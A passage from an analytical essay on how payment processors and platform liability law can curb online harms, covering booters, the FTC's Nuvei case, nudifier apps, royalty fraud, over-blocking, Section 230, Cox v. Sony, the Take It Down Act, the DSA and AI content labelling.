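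Researchers watched the payment pages of 23 booters for about six weeks in spring 2014, then began to report their PayPal accounts. PayPal investigated, froze the accounts with the money in them, and looked for other booters itself. The average account lasted 7.8 days before the reports and 3.1 days afterwards. The share of time when customers couldn't pay by PayPal rose from about 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters closed.

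There was no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, but several booters blamed the money that PayPal had frozen. Most of the survivors turned to other payment methods, including Bitcoin, but their customers don't seem to have liked the change. Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, persuaded less than 2% of its registered users to subscribe, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. But Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity.

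The booters opened 133 PayPal accounts after the reports began, up from 119 before, even though they kept losing the money in them. This suggests they had no good substitute for PayPal. Some hid their web address from PayPal by sending customers through another site first, and others gave payment details only to customers who asked. Somebody therefore had to keep looking for new accounts across 23 tiny businesses, which took a lot of work for each dollar of crime prevented.

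### Why a processor keeps a bad customer

In all these cases, someone outside the payment system went looking for the abuse. A processor left to itself has mixed incentives, because it earns a fee on every sale but loses money from chargebacks, fines and damage to its standing with the card networks. Under the decision rule, it should ignore any public harm that doesn't cause one of these losses.

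The card networks mostly watch chargebacks. Until April 2025, Visa monitored a merchant account if it had at least 100 disputes in a month and they made up more than about 1% of its transactions. Mastercard's thresholds were similar. Because the rule applied to each account separately, a merchant could stay under the 100-dispute minimum by spreading its sales over several accounts, a practice known as load balancing.

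The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the Canadian payment processor Nuvei of helping a merchant do this. The account below comes from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). Nuvei settled the case when the FTC filed it, so no court has tested the allegations.

Reimage showed people fake virus warnings and then sold them needless computer repairs by telephone. Nuvei and a company it bought in 2019 processed more than $30 million for Reimage between 2017 and 2023. Reimage's chargebacks exceeded 1% of sales in 57 of the 60 months from 2018 to 2022. In April 2021 Mastercard flagged one account because it had 112 chargebacks on about 2,600 sales, or 4.3%. If Reimage had split those sales evenly between two accounts, each would have had 56 chargebacks, below the threshold of 100.

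Nuvei kept processing payments for Reimage after being warned that it was running a scam. In early 2020 Microsoft made a test purchase, found the scam and reported it to Visa, which passed the report to Nuvei. Nuvei's head of risk advised dropping Reimage, but the chief operating officer of the subsidiary that held the account called it "very stable". Visa fined the subsidiary €25,000 in May 2020, and Nuvei recovered the fine from Reimage's sales. Nuvei processed $9.5 million for Reimage between the Microsoft report and the scam's closure in 2023.

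Nuvei's fees aren't public, but even a 3% fee on that $9.5 million would have earned it about $285,000, roughly ten times the fine, which Reimage paid anyway. Fines on distributors have the same weakness. The software sellers lost their accounts because a new complaint followed each time they found a bank, while Reimage faced occasional warnings from companies with less reason to persist.

Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million and to stop serving companies that sell technical support by telemarketing or through pop-up security warnings, according to the FTC's announcement. The payment is about 15% of what Nuvei processed for Reimage. If Nuvei had charged a 5% fee, it would have earned about $1.6 million, and the business would have lost money only if the chance of such a settlement was more than one in three. The deterrent is probably weaker than this suggests, because the settlement also covers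 other merchants. The settlement came more than six years after the Microsoft report.

In an earlier FTC settlement, the processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million. Paddle said the case concerned two of its more than 6,000 clients, according to PYMNTS's *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations*. A processor can do serious harm even if a very small share of its clients are bad, since a single scam of Reimage's size can take millions of dollars.

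### Deepfake apps and Civitai

Among sellers of synthetic media, the closest match to the pharmacies is the "nudifier", an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's consent. Most of the victims are women and girls. The first systematic audit of nudifiers, by Gibson and colleagues in 2025, covered 20 websites that charge for the service, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudifiers and reports that Visa and Mastercard enable the owners to make money.

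*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the companies that support the nudifier market, from AI developers to app stores and payment firms. It cites an estimate that nudifiers have earned over $36 million. If that were one year's income spread evenly over 200 services, each would make $180,000. At a high-risk rate of 10%, a processor would earn $18,000 a year from each, which is less than one fine of €25,000. A processor that expected one fine a year would lose money on the average nudifier, although it might still keep the largest as clients.

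Payment data doesn't show that a nudifier is harmful, because its customers get what they paid for and have no reason to dispute the charge. The victim isn't a party to the payment and may not know that the picture exists. Payment data didn't reveal counterfeit drug sales either, but drug companies had money, lawyers and a commercial reason to complain.

Card networks already have rules against some adult content and against merchants who misstate their business, so they may not need new ones to act. But no one pursues nudifiers as persistently as the software company that complained about each new account. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms about sexual deepfakes. The attorneys general could make test purchases, perhaps with photographs of consenting staff or of people who don't exist, and repeat them whenever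 a site reopened.

Sellers would probably adapt as the pharmacies did. They can describe a nudifier as a photo editor, and a customer who wants secrecy may be more willing than someone buying pills to pay in Bitcoin. Payment pressure also can't reach people who run open models on their own computers. It is an unlikely remedy for general products too. In December 2025, users of X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with its Grok chatbot, as Ding and colleagues note, but a payment firm would lose far more business by dropping X than by dropping a nudifier.

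Civitai is a site where people share image generation models, including modified versions that imitate a particular person. Its card processor dropped it in May 2025 because it allowed explicit AI images. At about the same time, Civitai banned models of real people. The timing suggests that payment firms can change a site's rules where years of public criticism have not, though Civitai was also under pressure from new laws. The ban didn't stop people from using models they had already downloaded. The processor's objection also went far beyond the harm to real people, since it covered explicit pictures of people who don't exist.

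### Royalty fraud has no customer to cut off

A test purchase works because it leads from the shop to the seller's bank. The trail stops at the platform when someone uploads songs, books or videos for a share of the platform's income:

| How the uploader earns money | Who takes the customer's payment | What a test purchase reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Sells goods from a shop that AI videos advertise | The uploader or a processor | The uploader's acquiring bank |
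| Sells subscriptions to a nudifier site | The site's owner or a processor | The owner's acquiring bank |
| Sells AI books on Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's acquiring bank |
| Collects royalties on AI songs | The streaming service | The service's acquiring bank |
| Shares advertising income from AI videos | The platform, from advertisers | Nothing about the uploader |

To punish Michael Smith through the merchant's account, Visa would have had to punish Spotify or Apple. Their subscribers were getting the music they paid for, so the fraud produced no unusual chargebacks. Even if it had, the disputes would have gone unnoticed among millions of honest payments.

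Smith's bank received the royalties by transfer, and they would have looked like a successful musician's income. Almost any bank can receive such a transfer, so an uploader who loses one account can open another or borrow someone else's. The distributor is in a better position to stop the payment because it can see what the uploader has submitted.

The company that supplied the debit cards for Smith's bots could have noticed that one customer was funding them all and using them to pay for streaming accounts in bulk. Cancelling the cards would have raised his cost per play. But the card company presumably earned something from the purchases and lost nothing to the fraud, so it had as little reason to look closely as Nuvei had with Reimage.

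### When payment firms block too much

The same power can shut out people who have broken no law. In July 2025 Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed some adult games and banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Days later Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search. An Australian group, Collective Shout, had been pressing payment firms to act over games that depicted rape and incest, but Itch.io hid other adult games too. It later restored its free adult games, which didn't need a payment firm.

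Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that damage the brand. A developer whose game disappeared therefore couldn't tell which company had made the decision, and had no contract with any of the payment firms that would allow an appeal.

A fixed fine can make a processor too strict with small, honest merchants and too lenient with a large scam. At a 3% fee, a merchant with $50,000 in yearly sales brings the processor $1,500. If the chance of a fine of about $27,000 is above one in 18, the processor does better to drop the merchant. A merchant with Reimage's $3 million in yearly sales brings in $90,000, so the processor would do better to keep it even if it were certain of one such fine every year.

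Governments can also cause over-blocking. In 2013 the US Department of Justice started Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that served fraudulent merchants. Critics said it led banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses, partly because a bank regulator had listed such trades as high-risk. Defenders said it targeted banks that had ignored signs of fraud. The department ended the operation in 2017.

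In the *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) on the FTC's Nuvei case, the commissioners accept that some bad merchants will get past even the most careful processor. If processors were liable for all of them, they would refuse to serve anyone without a long record, which would hurt new businesses most. Ferguson and Meador therefore say that the FTC must show that a processor knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing about the misconduct.

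This test would protect a processor that made an honest mistake, but not one that pleaded ignorance after skipping the checks card networks require. It does less for a developer on Itch.io, because the commissioners were describing when the FTC may punish a processor for doing too little. The test doesn't penalise a processor for dropping a lawful merchant. The pressure on the game shops came from a public campaign and the card networks' private rules.

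Acting on evidence about a particular sale would help more. Each complaint in *Priceless* concerned a counterfeit product that an investigator had bought, so the complaints threatened few honest shops. A payment firm could be required to identify the sale and the rule it broke, and to give the merchant time to respond.

Narrow rules are easier to get around. The two software programmes, for example, kept their accounts by dropping one company's products. A nudifier would find that harder because most of its business is making sexual pictures of people without their consent. A payment firm could therefore ban that one service without also banning adult games or drawings of imaginary people.

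## Legal liability and duties to act

Card networks and drug companies got banks to act by making bad customers expensive to keep. A government can do the same by making an intermediary pay for harm its customers cause, or by ordering it to act once it knows about the harm. Both approaches turn other people's losses into the company's own in the decision rule.

### When a third party should pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to rules that penalise private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who signs off a client's false accounts is a standard example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, summarises Kraakman's four conditions for such a rule:

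- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the people who commit it.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- They can stop it reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoers might turn to.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent customers. The internet strengthens the case for gatekeeper liability, because wrongdoers are often anonymous or abroad, and a few large companies handle most of the traffic and can monitor it with software.

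### How much liability is best

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that charges firms for access to its users, for example through advertising. Some of these firms are harmful, and the platform can keep them out by raising its price or pay for audits that detect and block some of them. If harmful firms had to pay for all the damage they did, they would stay away and there would be no need to hold the platform liable. The problem is firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they have too little money to pay or nobody can find them.

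Suppose that a safe advertiser gains $10 from reaching a user and a scammer gains $30. The scammer does $100 of harm to half the users it reaches, or $50 on average, and the safe advertiser does the same harm to 5% of them. Reaching a user with a scam therefore costs society $20 overall. The platform can't tell the two apart without an audit, so it charges both $10, the most that a safe advertiser will pay. Victims can't recover anything from the scammer. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions:

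| Platform pays, per $100 of harm | Average payment per scam contact | Platform's gain from blocking the contact | Amount of auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$10 | None |
| $20 | $10 | $0 | None |
| $60 | $30 | $20 | The best amount |
| $100 | $50 | $40 | Too much |

At $60, the platform gains as much from blocking a scam contact as society does. The general formula for the best level, when firms can pay little, is

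w_p = d − w_s − (1 − θ_g ÷ θ_b) × (ŵ − w_s)

where d is the harm, w_s is what the harmful firm itself pays, and θ_b and θ_g are the chances that a harmful and a safe firm cause harm. The threshold ŵ is the difference between the two firms' gains divided by the difference between those chances, here $20 ÷ 0.45, or about $44. If a harmful firm has to pay more than ŵ, a higher price hurts it more than a safe firm, and the platform can keep it out without audits.

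Full liability leads to too much auditing because the platform ignores the $20 that the scammer keeps after paying for access. Hua and Spier count that $20 as a benefit to society, which makes sense for a lawful business with harmful side effects but is odd for a fraud. If the scammer's profit is not counted, blocking a scam contact is worth $40, and full liability leads to the right amount of auditing in this example. The case for partial liability is therefore weakest for fraud and impersonation.

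The best level of liability is generally lower for a shopping platform, because buyers who expect bad products pay less, which gives the platform a reason to check its sellers. Musicians who lose royalties to fake plays are more like bystanders, since they never agreed to deal with the fraudster and can't take their business elsewhere.

### Whether liable companies remove too much

*Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, makes the main argument against liability, that it discourages companies from hosting what other people create. A company that pays for every harmful item it keeps, but nothing for deleting harmless ones, will delete anything doubtful. DistroKid's removals after Universal sued it are a recent example.

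Hua and Spier also consider mistakes but reach the opposite conclusion. When audits sometimes block safe firms, the platform loses those firms' payments and audits less, so the best level of liability is the same or higher. This result depends on the platform's price. In their example, the price takes a safe advertiser's entire gain, so the platform bears the full loss from blocking one by mistake. A distributor that removes an honest musician's album loses far less than the musician does, so the model leaves out most of the harm that worries CDT.

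Two small experiments support CDT. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes how Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American web host in 2003, then complained falsely that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for the declaration under penalty of perjury that US law requires, and the researchers wouldn't make one. In 2004 a Dutch group ran a similar test with a text from 1871, and seven of ten hosts took it down within three days. The customers didn't protest in either experiment, so the results show only that hosts rarely checked complaints. But the perjury declaration did stop a false complaint with almost no work by the host.

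The objection doesn't justify complete immunity. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics doesn't support broad immunity now that platforms can profit from bad actors and monitor them automatically. The law can also make companies pay for wrongful removals, or at least require them to hear appeals.

### Who asks for removal

Moore and Clayton compared how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online, mostly in 2007 and early 2008. Phishing sites imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Fake escrow agents pretend to hold a buyer's money until goods arrive. Mule-recruitment sites hire people to pass on stolen money. "Fast-flux" sites change their network addresses every few minutes, which makes them harder to remove.

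| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean hours online | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| The same, unknown to the company | Nobody in particular | 155 | 115 | 29 |
| Phishing, fast-flux | Banks | 314 | 96 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 | 188 |
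| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies, fast-flux | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

A median of zero means that most of the sites were gone before the researchers could visit them. The pharmacies stayed online about 14 times as long as phishing sites that used the same fast-flux technique, so the technique explains little of the difference. Phishing sites came down quickly, even though courts and police were seldom involved, because banks lost money while the sites were up and kept asking for their removal.

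In October 2007 one gang set up seven sites to recruit money mules in the name of Draper Investment, a real company, and all seven disappeared together within 62 hours. The gang then reused the design under an invented name, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. No company owned the invented name, so none had a reason to complain about its use.

Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed online longer than anything except the pharmacies. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, dealt directly with British hosts and expected removal within two days. When the host was abroad, it passed the report to that country's police or hotline instead of contacting the host. Banks and their contractors wrote directly to hosts anywhere in the world.

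The comparison is imperfect because Moore and Clayton didn't know how the sites with abuse images were hosted, companies may have heard first about the phishing sites that were easiest to remove, and the data are almost 20 years old. But the differences are very large, and the software companies that complained about every new merchant account had similar results with banks.

The closest parallel to royalty fraud is the use of websites to recruit money mules, who move stolen money for criminals. These sites harmed all the banks, but a bank that got one removed might mostly have helped its competitors, so the banks left the work to volunteers. The losses from fake plays are also spread over many rights holders, and few besides the record labels can afford to pursue the fraud. A law that requires removal only after a complaint works best for victims who can afford to keep complaining.

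### American immunity for users' content

After two early defamation cases, online services could reduce their legal risk by not screening content. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe wasn't liable for a newsletter in its online library, because it acted like a bookseller that doesn't read its stock. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival that screened its message boards, to the stricter standard for publishers.

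Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. It also protects them when they remove material in good faith. *Twenty Years of Intermediary Immunity* notes that websites may edit, delete or keep users' posts, and that responsibility normally stays with whoever wrote them.

Section 230 lets platforms screen content without being penalized for it, but doesn't penalize them if they fail to. Hua and Spier cite *Goddard v. Google*, in which users sued Google over an advertiser that had tricked them into buying unwanted phone services. The court dismissed the case because of Section 230. A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the immunity by suing a platform over its own conduct, as Rhode Island does when it alleges that Meta's advertising tools helped scammers. The immunity also doesn't cover federal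 crimes or intellectual property, so copyright has separate rules.

### Copyright after *Cox v. Sony*

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers online services a "safe harbour" from copyright damages under certain conditions. They must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and those that host material must remove it promptly when a rights holder sends a valid notice. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the service must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the dispute has gone to court. Services therefore have a reason to act on complaints but little reason to look for infringement before they receive one.

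The safe harbour is useful only to companies that might otherwise be liable, and the Supreme Court has made liability less likely. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018 for keeping customers whom rights holders had repeatedly accused of downloading music illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Court unanimously reversed the verdict (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Seven justices held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intends the infringement, and that knowing particular customers infringe isn't enough. Rights holders can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

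Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law too far. She argued that internet providers now have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep meeting them as extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, 2026).

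Cox only carried its customers' traffic, so the ruling's effect on companies that store and display uploads is less clear. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the decision but say that its effect on hosting platforms still needs working out. The first test was a suit by music publishers against the social media platform X over users' videos. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim that X itself infringed but let the contributory claim proceed (Complete Music Update, 2026). Two days after the *Cox* ruling, X Corp. told the judge that the Supreme Court had rejected the basis for letting that claim proceed (*Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference*, 2026). In July the two sides agreed to end the case permanently (Mealey's, *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake Of Cox*, 2026). An agreed dismissal sets no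 precedent, but the publishers accepted it after three years of litigation.

Companies that make generators can also use the ruling as a defence. Midjourney, an image generator, has used it to try to narrow a suit by Hollywood studios. The studios reply that they can still sue over deliberate promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

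Rights holders can also claim vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it could stop. An appeals court had already rejected that claim in *Cox* because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The same reasoning might protect distributors that charge a flat annual fee, although the appeals court's ruling doesn't bind courts in Delaware, where Universal sued DistroKid. After *Cox*, plaintiffs have good reason to argue that a company infringed directly, as Universal does.

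### The Take It Down Act

Congress set a much stricter rule for intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish them without the subject's consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties, which were about $53,000 per violation when the law passed.

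If a post earns a platform ten cents and ignoring a removal request risks a $53,000 penalty, removing the post makes financial sense whenever the chance of being penalised is above about one in 530,000. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and it has no counter-notice procedure. Requests need a signature and a statement of good faith, but not the declaration under penalty of perjury that stopped the false complaint to the American host in 2003. Platforms are therefore likely to remove too much, though victims of fake nudes have usually struggled to get images taken down.

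The Act avoids the weakness that Moore and Clayton found in the handling of abuse images, because victims can go directly to the platform without waiting for the police. But victims still have to find each picture and send a new request to every site where it appears. The Act regulates publication, so it doesn't force a nudifier to close if it only returns pictures to the customer who ordered them.

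### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. It forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. Lefouili and Madio (2022) warned in *The economics of platform liability* that Europe's earlier version of this exemption gave platforms a reason not to look for illegal content. The Act partly addresses this by stating that companies don't lose their protection merely because they investigate voluntarily.

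It also tries to limit both wrongful removals and failures to remove illegal material. Platforms must explain removals and cuts to an uploader's payments, and offer a free appeal. They must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material and stop processing complaints from people who frequently send baseless ones. Shopping platforms must collect identity and payment details from professional sellers.

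Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a broader duty to assess and reduce certain risks, including the spread of illegal content and manipulation by bots or fake accounts, which gives them a reason to act before anyone complains. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements relied on this kind of duty. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, none of which involved synthetic media.

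### Labels in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. These duties started to apply on 2 August 2026, although EU lawmakers negotiated a few more months for generators already on sale to add the marks. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

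The marks would help streaming services only if the services read them, which the AI Act doesn't require. An original AI song that doesn't imitate a real singer probably isn't a deepfake, so its uploader may not have to tell listeners that it was made with AI.

China goes further, with rules in force since 1 September 2025 that require AI services to add both a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Uploaders must declare AI content, and platforms must check for the hidden label. If a file has none, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI when its software finds traces. The rules also ban tools for removing labels. Chinese regulators have since run campaigns against unlabelled material.

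This shares the work among the developer, the uploader and the platform, so a dishonest uploader has to get past all three. It also gives platforms a legal reason to run detectors, which European and American platforms mostly do voluntarily. But a label doesn't stop an item from earning money, and Deezer's experience suggests that labels alone do little to reduce uploads.

### Lawful uploads in bulk

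Suppose that someone uploads 10,000 original AI songs that copy nobody and have no fake plays. The rules would affect the account as follows:

| Rule | Effect on the account |
|---|---|
| Section 230 | The service can keep or delete the songs |
| US copyright safe harbour | None, unless a rights holder complains about a particular song |
| Take It Down Act | None |
| Digital Services Act | No duty to remove the songs, and usually a right to an explanation and an appeal if a platform does |
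| EU AI Act | The generator has to mark the files |
| Chinese labelling rules | Every song needs a label |

The Digital Services Act mentions volume once, where it exempts platforms from explaining why they removed "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The exemption would help against networks of bots and fake accounts, but it is hard to apply to a hobbyist who uploads openly.

Kraakman's first condition, serious misconduct, helps explain the gap, because uploading many songs isn't misconduct in itself. Lawmakers would have to decide how many songs are too many, and a numerical limit would also catch composers with large catalogues. Rules about accounts, such as Taiwan's identity checks for advertisers, are easier for lawmakers because they don't require anyone to judge the content.

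Fake plays are different because they are already fraud. Prosecutions are rare, and a service that pays out a fixed pool loses little by paying for fake plays, so Kraakman's first two conditions hold. The third condition holds better for streaming services than for distributors, because each service decides which plays it pays for. None of the laws above makes a service repay rights holders for fake plays it failed to catch.

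In the earlier invented example of a $100 million royalty pool, the third unit of screening cost $100,000 and saved rights holders $150,000, while the fourth cost the same and saved them only $60,000. A service would buy exactly the three worthwhile units if such a duty made it bear between about 67% and 167% of rights holders' losses, which suggests the law wouldn't have to set the share precisely.

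Measuring the losses would be harder. If a service had to repay only the fake plays it later discovered, it would have an incentive not to look for them, the same incentive the *Prodigy* ruling created in 1995, so an outside auditor would have to examine the play records. The service might also discard more genuine plays to protect itself, but that harms a musician far less than losing an album.
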